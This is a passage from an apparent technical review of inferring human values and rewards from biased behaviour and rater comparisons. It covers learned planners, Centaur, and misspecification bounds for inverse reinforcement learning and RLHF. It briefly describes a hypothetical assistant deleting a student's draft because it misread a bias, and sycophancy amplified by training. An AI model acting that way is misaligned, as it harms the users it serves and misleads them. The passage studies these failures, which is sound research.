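This test assumes that people want to win. Someone who wanted to lose, and always worked against their own wishes, would play just as well as the cake-lover. The test also assumes that people plan the same way when they choose desserts as when they play. Using known-answer questions for raters likewise assumes that raters want to choose the correct answer and that they have the same bias on other questions. Both assumptions are much easier to accept than a claim about all of a person's values, and developers can test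 the second by measuring the bias on several kinds of question.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Raters' comparisons are a narrow kind of behaviour, and we know more exactly what they can reveal. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that an even split between answers A and B could mean three very different things, which anonymous forced choices can't distinguish.

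| What is happening | Two different raters disagree | The same rater, asked twice, disagrees | Raters abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires one | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Developers should respond differently to each case, perhaps by averaging out the noise in the first, personalising the system in the second and asking a better question in the third. Asking the same raters again identifies the second case, and letting them abstain identifies the third. Telling all three cases apart, or mixtures of them, requires both methods. The proof assumes that a rater's repeated answers are independent apart from the rater's stable preferences, so developers would need to prevent raters from answering from memory.

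With more than two answers, pairwise comparisons can also hide which types of rater exist. Suppose half of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, but everyone's second choice is B in the first and A in the second. If each rater makes one anonymous comparison, no amount of data will show which answer is the compromise. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies this problem, and Raheja and Pochhi report that identifying hidden types requires rankings of at least three answers.

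Even the average reward can be impossible to determine. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of rater and summaries of different lengths.

| Rater type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
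| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, so standard training ranks them first. The votes would be the same if all raters were alike and valued medium summaries about 0.013 more than the others, in which case medium summaries would be the best.

Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons don't, in general, reveal the average reward across types of rater. If each comparison comes with a second one by the same rater, developers can partly correct for the differences between raters. If every type judges every pair, developers can find the best single policy. But any method that trains the policy directly, without fitting a reward model for each type, can find it only by discarding every pair on which the types disagree.

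Another approach is to ask about answers one at a time. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, describe each answer by the mean r and the spread s of the rewards that people assign to it, assuming a normal distribution. Comparisons alone can't determine these numbers, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Two extra judgments of each answer solve this, for example whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. If these correspond to rewards above τ₁ and τ₂, then

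s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁

Here z₁ and z₂ are the shares of people who say yes to each question, converted into standard deviations so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If τ₁ is 0 and τ₂ is 1, an answer that 84% of people call acceptable and 50% call good has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. An answer that 98% call acceptable and 50% call good also has a mean of 1, but its spread is only about 0.5. People agree more about the second answer, although a direct comparison between the two would split evenly.

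These methods recover how people's judgments vary, but they can't reveal a bias that all raters share. Raters who overvalue length will do so again when asked a second time. They will also call too many long wrong answers good, which raises the estimated mean. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the extra judgments came from other reward models and AI judges, which may share the bias.

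## Learning planning biases from data

The planners described so far contain only the mistakes that researchers thought to include. If a person makes a different mistake, the algorithm will explain it as a preference. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An algorithm that models only hyperbolic discounting might conclude instead that the student enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

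Shah and colleagues tried to learn a person's planner, including any biases, from their behaviour. Behaviour alone can't determine both a planner and a reward function, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. They then tried adding one of two further assumptions: that the developers know what the person wanted in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to optimal.

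### A planner that a network can learn

Value iteration is a standard way to plan on a map. It repeatedly updates the value of each square from the values of the squares next to it, so value spreads outwards from the rewards. The person then moves towards higher values. Shah and colleagues used a neural network that performs ten of these updates but learns the update rule from data. In principle, it could learn a rule in which value fades too fast with distance, which would produce short-sighted behaviour.

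The network takes a map and a set of rewards, and outputs the probability of each move from each square. It is differentiable, so developers can calculate how a small change to its weights or to the rewards would affect those probabilities. They can then fit the network's output to a person's moves by adjusting the weights if they know the rewards, or the rewards if they already have the weights.

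The first algorithm learns the planner from 7,000 maps on which the person's rewards are known, then keeps the planner fixed and infers the rewards on 1,000 other maps. Reddy and colleagues used known tasks in the same way to learn people's beliefs about physics.

The second algorithm has no known rewards, so it starts from an optimal planner:

1. Generate 7,000 maps with random rewards, calculate the best moves, and train the network to imitate them.
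2. Keep this planner fixed and make a first estimate of the rewards behind the real person's moves.
3. Adjust the planner and the rewards together until they fit those moves better.

The last step does not force the planner to stay near-optimal, so the algorithm relies on its starting point to reach a sensible explanation instead of a reversed one.

The researchers tested both algorithms on simulated people in 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. One simulated person was optimal, and two were the naive and sophisticated discounters of Evans and colleagues. A myopic person saw only nearby rewards. An overconfident one underestimated the chance of slipping and walked beside penalties, while an underconfident one took long detours around them. Each of these six also had a noisy version that chose moves by the Boltzmann rule,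 making twelve in all.

### How much reward the algorithms recovered

To score an algorithm, Shah and colleagues planned optimally for the rewards it had inferred, then measured what fraction of the maximum true reward the plan earned. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational person, then used it to infer rewards. The last column shows results from an exact calculation that replaces the network and does not account for bias.

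| Simulated people | Network, assumed optimal | Network, assumed Boltzmann | Learned from known rewards | Learned from an optimal start | Exact planner, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six without noise | 87% | 75% | 87% | 87% | 96% |
| Six with noise | 47% | 85% | 92% | 86% | 48% |
| Noisy discounters only | 52% | 76% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| All twelve | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

Both learning algorithms beat both fixed assumptions on average, as the researchers had predicted. But much of this advantage comes from handling noise. Five of the six people without noise were biased, yet assuming that all six were optimal worked just as well as learning their biases. A developer who knew only whether each person was noisy, and chose between the two fixed assumptions accordingly, would have averaged about 86%, the same as the second algorithm.

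The noisy discounters provide the clearest evidence that learning a bias can help. Knowing some rewards raised the score for them from 76% to 99%, while the second algorithm made no difference. But known rewards weren't always an advantage. For the noisy overconfident person, the first algorithm, which uses them, scored 79% and the second scored 86%. Shah and colleagues think this is because the first algorithm doesn't start from an optimal planner, which is a good starting point for most of these people.

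They also suggest why ignoring the biases often did little harm. In these grids, a plan can earn nearly the maximum reward by going to the best square and staying there. As long as the person eventually gets there, an algorithm can identify that square without modelling why they took a detour, so correcting for the biases could improve the results only a little.

The network's own errors reduced the reward more. When the simulated person was optimal, the exact planner recovered 98% of the reward and the learned planners between 86 and 89%. One reason may be that the network's ten updates carry value only about ten squares, while crossing the grid from corner to corner takes at least 26 moves. The exact planner did nearly as well on most of the noise-free biased people, but it failed badly on some of the noisy ones, so even an exact planner needs a roughly correct model of the human.

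Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the loss from using an approximate planner "dwarfed" that benefit. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems would need a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in known human biases. They expected better planning networks to make the approach more practical.

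Real people would be harder to learn from. The algorithms learned from 8,000 complete sets of moves by a single simulated person. Each set contained a move for every open square on a map, giving at least 784,000 choices in total. The algorithms could also work from individual routes, but those contain less information. The researchers also assume that someone plans in the same way across tasks. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, since people often have special rules of thumb for particular tasks.

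### Learning only how long people think

One middle ground is to write most of the planner by hand and learn a single quantity with a clear meaning. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, learn how much computation a person does before acting. In one example, someone prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find, but goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one is harder to work out but just as long. A limit on how far the person searches can explain the switch, but the usual Boltzmann model can't, because the value of each route hasn't changed.

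The budget b might be the number of moves a person looks ahead. It can vary from one decision to the next, so the model averages over it:

P(action) = Σ_b P(b) × P(action | values, b)

For example, suppose people turn left at a fork 80% of the time when they look two moves ahead and 10% of the time when they look ten moves ahead. If a group with the same goal turns left 45% of the time, the model infers that half of the decisions came from looking two moves ahead and half from looking ten moves ahead, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

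Jacob and colleagues use planning methods that improve their answer step by step, so a single long search also produces the answer for every smaller budget. Running a separate search for each budget would be slow.

Jacob and colleagues first tested this on simulated people in a maze with five exits of different value, who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The method recovered these look-ahead limits almost perfectly and predicted 44% of new moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. This was an easy case because the same kind of planner had generated the behaviour. Even so, the researchers attribute the remaining errors to the inferred values of the exits, which a developer would most want to know.

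The other two tests used real people. In the first, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out, and the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player will interpret a word. In the second, people play chess, and the budget is the number of positions they examine.

| Task | What the model predicts | Best rival model | Budget model |
|---|---|---|---|
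| Colours, grouped by players' skill | The colour the speaker means | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colours, grouped by difficulty | The colour the speaker means | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess, grouped by player's rating | The next move | 43.8% | 44.2% |

The gains in accuracy are tiny, and in one case the budget model did worse, but the learned budgets can still be informative about how people plan. Chess players with higher ratings, stronger opponents or more time had larger budgets. In the colour game, the weakest players seemed to take words literally, while stronger players sometimes reasoned about their partner.

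In both human tests, the researchers already knew the person's goal, which was either to win at chess or to communicate the right colour. They measured how people plan for a known goal, which is the first half of the problem. Neither test involved helping someone whose goal was unknown.

### Models trained on millions of human choices

Developers might use a large network trained on many kinds of human behaviour as their human model, instead of building a planner for each task. The best-known example is Centaur, introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model, fine-tuned on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices. The experiments are written out as text, and the network learns to predict each participant's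 next choice from the instructions and everything that happened earlier in the session.

For people who were not in its training data, Centaur gave the choice they actually made a typical probability of 64%, compared with 57% for specialised cognitive models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also predicted choices better than these alternatives when Binz and colleagues replaced the spaceships in a familiar experiment with magic carpets or added a third option to a gambling task.

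Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating their behaviour over a whole task. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one of two options pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. A rule that always repeats the person's last choice predicts most turns correctly, but it never switches options when it plays by itself. When Centaur played using its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all.

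The two groups also disagree about a task that tests how people balance trying new options against using familiar ones. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing alone, scored about as well as people and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it did not explore more when it had more turns left. The disagreement matters for inverse planning, which has to simulate what a person with given values would do over a series of choices.

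Other critics suspect that Centaur relies on shortcuts. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that it has a fundamental weakness in understanding instructions. In four experiments, Centaur kept much of its accuracy when they removed the instructions. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated this kind of test on 27 experiments with eight smaller models trained on the same data. Removing the instructions reduced the models' advantage over guessing by only 16%. But hiding what participants saw and the feedback they received, while keeping their past choices, made the models perform worse than chance. So these models use the content of the experiments, even if they make little use of the instructions.

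Oh and Gobet found a more serious limit. On familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion. But on 18 experiments from outside the training data, only three of their fourteen trained models beat the best ordinary language model in the study. A developer would want to use such a model on people judging AI-written code or medical advice, which is very different from experimental tasks such as choosing between two slot machines.

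*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests 20 models on economic games, personality surveys and related tasks. General language models tended to understate how much people differ from one another. Models trained on behaviour captured that variety better but were often worse at predicting individuals. A model of human decisions needs to do both, and one that understates the variety will infer too much from an unusual choice. The benchmark also tests whether models can infer a person's age or personality scores from their behaviour, but not whether they can infer what the person values.

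### Language models expect people to be too rational

Developers who ask an ordinary language model what people would do may get predictions that are too rational, even though the model's training data includes a great deal about human error. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested models' predictions of people's choices in 9,831 problems, such as whether to take $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payout. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule and only 0.61 with people's choices. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o gave less rational answers that were closer to what humans do.

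Liu and colleagues then tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. Models saw 47 choices between bags of sweets and judged how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. Choosing one sweet over a bag of two others, for example, suggests a strong liking for it. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices correlated with people's ranking at 0.97. People also interpret each other's choices as though everyone were rational, though they don't choose rationally themselves.

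This makes the error hard to notice. A developer who checks a language model's inferences by asking people whether they look right would find close agreement, although the model and the people may both be mistaking errors for preferences. Evans and colleagues had the same difficulty when they judged their inferences about Alice and Beth by what observers thought.

The models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones aren't more human-like in every respect. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that as models become more advanced, their answers to questions about preferences look more like people's, but their answers to questions about beliefs are often rational where people's are not. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. That training made them worse at matching human behaviour,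 especially the newer models. Developers who want a model of human behaviour may therefore do better to start from one that hasn't had this training.

Even when a model shows the same bias as people, it may do so for a different reason. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. All 12 were more likely to choose the expensive product when the purchase was described as a treat or an upgrade than when it was described as routine, on average more than twice as likely. Under the theory the researchers were testing, people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. In the ten models where the researchers could measure this, both changes occurred in only 26% of the combinations of model and description, close to the 25% expected if each change were equally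 likely to go either way.

The researchers made the comparison with a theory of human choice and did not ask people the same questions. Still, the difference would matter to a developer trying to remove the effect of the description. Someone who has stopped noticing prices and someone who has started to value quality more may both buy the expensive jam, but they will respond differently when its price doubles.

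### Predicting a choice and explaining it

Shah and colleagues' experiments show how much a method's ability to predict behaviour can differ from its ability to explain it. They also ran a version of their second algorithm that learned the planner and the rewards together from scratch, without starting from an optimal planner. They then moved the walls, kept the rewards in place, and measured how often each method predicted the simulated person's next move, averaging the results over all twelve simulated people.

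| Method | Moves predicted | Reward recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Learned together, without the optimal start | 69% | 3% |
| Learned from an optimal start | 61% | 86% |
| Learned from known rewards | 60% | 90% |
| Exact planner, no bias | 24% | 72% |

The method that predicted moves best learned almost nothing about what people wanted. Its combination of planner and rewards produced the right moves, but the rewards were useless to anyone planning with them. Many squares have several equally good moves, which lowers all the prediction scores but can't account for the 3%. A developer who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that was worst at learning what people wanted.

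Centaur has a similar gap. To invert a human model, developers need to change the person's values and see how the predicted choices change. Centaur takes in a description of the situation and a record of past choices, but has no separate input for values. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur also lacks some of the limits that cause human mistakes. O'Grady (2025) reports the criticism that it can recall far more digits than a person can.

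Psychology experiments may be able to supply the values. In many of them, participants are trying to earn points, so the researchers know roughly what they want. These experiments could serve the same purpose as Shah and colleagues' maps with known rewards. Developers could train a model on them, then describe different goals to it and ask which goal makes a person's choices most likely. This would work only if the model responds to a change of goal as a person would. The finding that such models make little use of instructions is a reason to doubt that it would.

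A good predictor can help researchers write a better human model by hand. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, suggested that people were counting the positive ratings and using the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In those cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules lowered the formula's score from 181.7 to 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur (lower is better).

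Anyone can read the resulting rule, and it predicts as well as a network with 70 billion parameters. But the rule alone doesn't show whether people are making a mistake, because that depends on what they want. They are wrong to give an unreliable expert the same weight as a reliable one if they want the product most likely to be good, but they should count the ratings if they want a product that most reviewers like.

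## What a wrong model of the human costs

Every method that inverts a human model relies on a model that is at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a mostly accurate model is enough to infer mostly accurate rewards. If it is, developers can start with a rough model and improve it, but if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the rewards, the problem may be insurmountable in practice. Researchers have proved results that support each possibility.

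### Biases as changes to a planning equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared different biases by writing each one as a change to the Bellman equation, the rule that value iteration applies repeatedly in order to plan:

V(s) = max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r + γ × V(s′))

V(s) is the value of being in situation s. For each action a and each situation s′ that could come next, the equation adds the reward r for getting there to the value of s′, which is multiplied by the discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) because it comes later. It then averages these sums, weighting each by the probability P of s′. A rational person takes the action with the highest average.

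| Part changed | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| max | Better actions are only more likely, not certain | Boltzmann noise |
| P | Likely outcomes seem even likelier | Illusion of control |
| P | Good outcomes seem likelier than they are | Optimism |
| r | Large amounts shrink, and losses can weigh more than gains | Loss aversion |
| r + γ × V(s′) | Only the best moment counts, not the total | Neglect of duration |
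| γ | Later rewards count for too little | Short-sightedness |

Chan and colleagues simulated people with these biases because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check an inference against it. They used 20 small, randomly generated decision problems with 64 possible reward functions, and measured how much probability exact Bayesian inference assigned to the true reward function.

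### What a biased person can reveal

When the algorithm knew the bias and its strength, biased people were often more informative than rational ones. Given enough data, every bias except loss aversion made people more informative for at least one strength of the bias. But strong biases usually made inference worse.

Biases can make people's values easier to infer, because rational people with different values often do the same thing. In one of the test grids, a person stands beside a hole, with one reward above and another below. Falling in loses 10 points, and each reward is worth at most 4. Moves go in the intended direction 80% of the time and slip to one side or the other 20% of the time, so moving up or down carries about a 10% risk of falling in. A rational person steps away from the hole first, whichever reward is larger, so that step gives no evidence of which reward they prefer.

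An optimist heads straight for the larger reward. In this model, optimism multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(ω × value), with ω = 3.16, and then rescales. If the good outcome is worth 4 and the hole −10, the 10% risk shrinks to less than one in a billion billion, so the optimist ignores the hole and their first step shows which reward they prefer.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge into a lane with two slower cars. The algorithm had to infer which of four weights the driver gave to keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the algorithm typically assigned the true weight a probability of 25%, no better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which raised the typical probability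 to 50%.

Even random errors can be informative. A perfectly rational person always picks an option worth 1 over one worth 0, and would do the same if the better option were worth 3. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks the better option 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so the frequency of their mistakes shows how strongly they prefer it.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people could even learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. They haven't tested this with real people, and it would help only if the robot modelled the short-sightedness accurately.

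### When the algorithm assumes the wrong bias

Assuming that biased people were merely noisy did much more harm than the biases themselves. In some cases, the algorithm would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. With 64 possible reward functions, the prior gives each a probability of 1/64, but an algorithm that misreads a bias can become nearly certain of a wrong reward function and give the true one a probability of one in a million.

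For example, a short-sighted person in a grid sees only the nearby reward and walks to it. A Boltzmann-rational person would do this only if the distant reward weren't much better, so the algorithm infers that it isn't. But the person's choice provides no information about the distant reward.

An approximate model often avoided most of this damage. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough to do much better than assuming the person's errors were random noise. It was also often enough to model short-sightedness as a low discount factor when the person actually stopped planning after a fixed number of steps, or the reverse.

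The comparison probably overstates the benefit of modelling each bias. In the random problems, the noisy model used β = 10, which treats people as very reliable. Some of the harm may therefore have come from this overconfidence, which developers can reduce without knowing anything about the bias.

### A limit on the error

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first proves that, when actions can vary continuously, for any assumed model and any set of observed actions there is a possible person who behaves almost identically to the model but whose true rewards are very far from the inferred ones. The proof constructs this person by changing the model's behaviour only in tiny regions around the observed actions. These regions hardly affect the average difference between the person and the model, but all the data comes from them.

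Real biases are unlikely to line up with the data like this. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that rule it out, and proved that

expected (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2 / c) × D

Here θ is the number or list of numbers that defines the rewards. D measures the error in the human model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour. In each situation, the divergence is the average of ln(p / q), where p is the real probability of the action the person takes and q is the probability the model gives it. D is the average divergence over the situations the person encounters.

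The constant c measures how sharply the fit gets worse as θ moves away from its best-fitting value. With unlimited data, the assumed model can't fit better than the truth at any θ, and at the true θ it fits worse by D. Choosing a different θ can therefore improve the fit by at most D. If the fit always curves by at least c, and the true θ is a distance d from the best-fitting θ, then the true θ fits worse than the best one by at least (c / 2) × d². So d² can't exceed 2D / c.

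In the arithmetic example, raters choose the short correct answer 38% of the time, but a model without length bias predicts 73% at the true reward gap of 1, so D is about 0.27. If the possible reward gaps run from −3 to 3, c is 0.045 for the standard model, so the squared error is at most 12 and the error at most 3.5. The actual error is 1.5, which is well within the limit but large enough to rank the wrong answer first.

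The bound requires a single best-fitting θ, which comparisons and behaviour often don't provide. It also requires the curvature condition, which Hong and colleagues impose on both the real behaviour and the assumed model. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely again. They give a simple grid that violates this condition, in which moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

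They also bound D for two biases, false beliefs about what actions do and a wrong discount factor. Both bounds grow in proportion to the error, but they are very loose when people care about the distant future. With γ = 0.98, as in their grids, the bound for false beliefs includes a factor of 1 / (1 − γ)² = 2,500. Their experiments are therefore better evidence than the formulas.

### Tests in grids and Lunar Lander

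In three grids, simulated people could cross dangerous ground to a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer place worth 1. Their moves went astray 30% of the time. Some people underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted. An algorithm tried to infer the value of the goal while assuming they had neither bias. Small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred value, which grew without sudden jumps as the model became less accurate.

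Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the algorithm had to infer the position of the landing pad. The simulated players either misjudged the power of their thrusters or hadn't finished learning the game.

They then collected games from ten real people, who often crashed before moving far enough sideways, and trained a network to imitate the group. They used mixtures of a near-optimal player and this network as the assumed model. The error in the inferred position shrank as the network's share of the mixture grew.

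These results are encouraging, but each test had only one unknown number. The mixtures also moved straight towards the right human model, which real improvements may not do. Adding a real bias to a model can move its predictions further from what people do. Suppose raters add 1.5 units to long answers for their length and subtract 1 for the jargon that long answers tend to contain. Ignoring both biases gives an error of 0.5, and correcting only the length bias increases it to 1.

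### Which errors leave the ranking intact

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors are harmless for every possible reward function. Their weaker standard requires the inferred rewards to make the same behaviour optimal as the true ones, and their stricter standard requires them to rank all behaviour in the same order. The stricter standard matters when a system can't achieve the best behaviour and has to choose among the alternatives.

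| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best behaviour unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None; even a correct model can't guarantee the ranking |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person's most frequent action is always the best one | Only a wrong β |

This supports the usual preference for the Boltzmann model. People can deviate from it in many ways without misleading the algorithm about what is best, as long as they choose the best action more often than any other. The raters in the arithmetic example don't meet this condition, and neither does the person who usually stops at the snack bar.

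Neither model is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions do. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this holds however small the mistake is. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all behaviour the same way. If the assumed discount factor is wrong at all, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large.

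For example, suppose a reward function gives a reward of 990 for arriving at a certain place and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it on the next step. For someone with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, these cancel exactly, because 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.99 can therefore add both to the inferred rewards without changing how well they fit the person's behaviour. If γ is really 0.98, each visit is worth 990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10. A system that planned with these rewards and the right discount factor would go out of its way to visit a place the person doesn't care about. Making the reward and the penalty a hundred times larger would fit just as well and make each visit worth 1,000.

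Wrong probabilities cause the same trouble. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, adding 1,000 to the reward for one and subtracting 1,000 from the other leaves the action's average reward unchanged. If the real probabilities are 51% and 49%, the average rises by 20.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The theories are compatible. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function, including ones with huge rewards that cancel out, and require a guarantee that holds for all of them. Hong and colleagues assume that one set of rewards fits best, and their experiments infer only the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad. This rules out huge cancelling rewards, so a slightly wrong discount factor does only slight damage.

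Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of their negative results, but developers would then have to be sure the person's real values fit the restriction. That is easy for the position of a landing pad, but not for what someone wants from a city plan or a medical treatment.

The two groups also measure errors in the rewards differently. Suppose a person prefers A to B by 0.01 units and the algorithm infers that they prefer B by 0.01. By Hong and colleagues' measure, this error is tiny. Skalse and Abate rescale the rewards first, so by their measure it is a complete reversal. Under any standard noisy model, even small errors in the observed behaviour can therefore lead to large errors by Skalse and Abate's measure, because people who are nearly indifferent act almost alike whichever option they prefer. With β = 1, a person who prefers A by 0.01 would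 choose A 50.25% of the time, and a person who prefers B by 0.01 would choose A 49.75% of the time.

A tiny gap in inferred reward may mean that the person hardly cares, in which case the mistake does little harm. It may also mean that they care a great deal but choose badly, since only the product of β and the rewards affects their choices. A system that optimises hard will pursue the option with the higher inferred reward, however small the gap.

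Neither theory shows how large the errors would be for real people with complicated values. Skalse and Abate prove that certain guarantees are impossible, but they don't prove that inference usually fails. Hong and colleagues give a bound that is useful only where developers can check its conditions, and they warn that relying on it elsewhere could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anyone noticing.

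### Measuring reliability as a cheap repair

Measuring β on known goals takes less work than modelling each bias. Ghosal and colleagues do this by fitting a separate β to each type of feedback, whereas the discounting methods described earlier set one for each judgment. Their feedback types were demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which a person halts a robot partway through its route. In their simulations, five pieces of feedback on each of four known goals were enough for a useful estimate.

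Overestimating β turned out to be worse than underestimating it. If a person picks an option g units worse than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward function is at most e^(−β × g). When g is 2, this is 37% for an assumed β of 0.5 but only 0.005% for a β of 5, so at the higher value one mistake can almost rule out the true reward function. A β that is too low mostly makes the algorithm cautious. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones at any β.

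This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that a wrong β is harmless, because they assume unlimited data. The algorithm can then compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards, which leaves the ranking unchanged. With five demonstrations, β determines how much a single mistake counts.

Fitting β helped with short-sightedness and when the simulated people cared only about the best moment, although knowing the actual bias often worked much better. It didn't help with optimism, because the best β for an optimist varied from one goal to another and a value measured on known goals didn't carry over. With some strong biases, the behaviour looked about equally consistent with every reward function, and no β could recover the right one.

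Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who gave demonstrations with deliberately slippery controls and compared routes in an easier task. Fitting β improved the results for demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people already answered well. It helped most when the algorithm could choose which type of feedback to request. The study is small, but fitting β is easy enough that developers have little reason to leave it at 1. If they can't measure β, they should use a low estimate.

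### How training magnifies the remaining error

In RLHF, the harm from a wrong reward also depends on how hard the system optimises it. Suppose the two answers in the arithmetic example are equally likely before training. The table shows how often the system gives the long wrong answer after training, for different estimates of the length bias. The true value is 1.5. λ is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a lower λ means harder optimisation.

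| Length bias assumed | Correct answer's lead | Wrong answers, λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 62% | 99.3% | nearly 100% |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 52% | 73% | 99.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 48% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 27% | under 0.01% | nearly 0% |

Under weak optimisation pressure, estimates of 0.4 and 0.6 lead to almost the same system, but under strong pressure one system is nearly always wrong and the other nearly always right. Strong optimisation is useful when the correction gets the order right, but it can also turn a small error that would otherwise matter little into a system that is nearly always wrong.

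Shapira and colleagues work out the general version for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. To measure the bias in raters' choices, they take every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer to a prompt, find the share p of raters who prefer the agreeing answer, and average ln(p / (1 − p)) over the pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the choices exactly, this average equals the mean reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. If the fit is only approximate, a large enough positive average still guarantees that agreeing answers have the higher mean reward.

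The statistic can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time in the rest. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09. The reward model therefore scores correction slightly higher than agreement on average, because the few lopsided losses outweigh the many narrow wins.

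The condition for amplification uses more than the mean rewards. Let M be the average of e^(reward / λ) over the answers of one kind that the starting model might give. Training makes agreement more common on a prompt exactly when

M(agreeing) > M(correcting)

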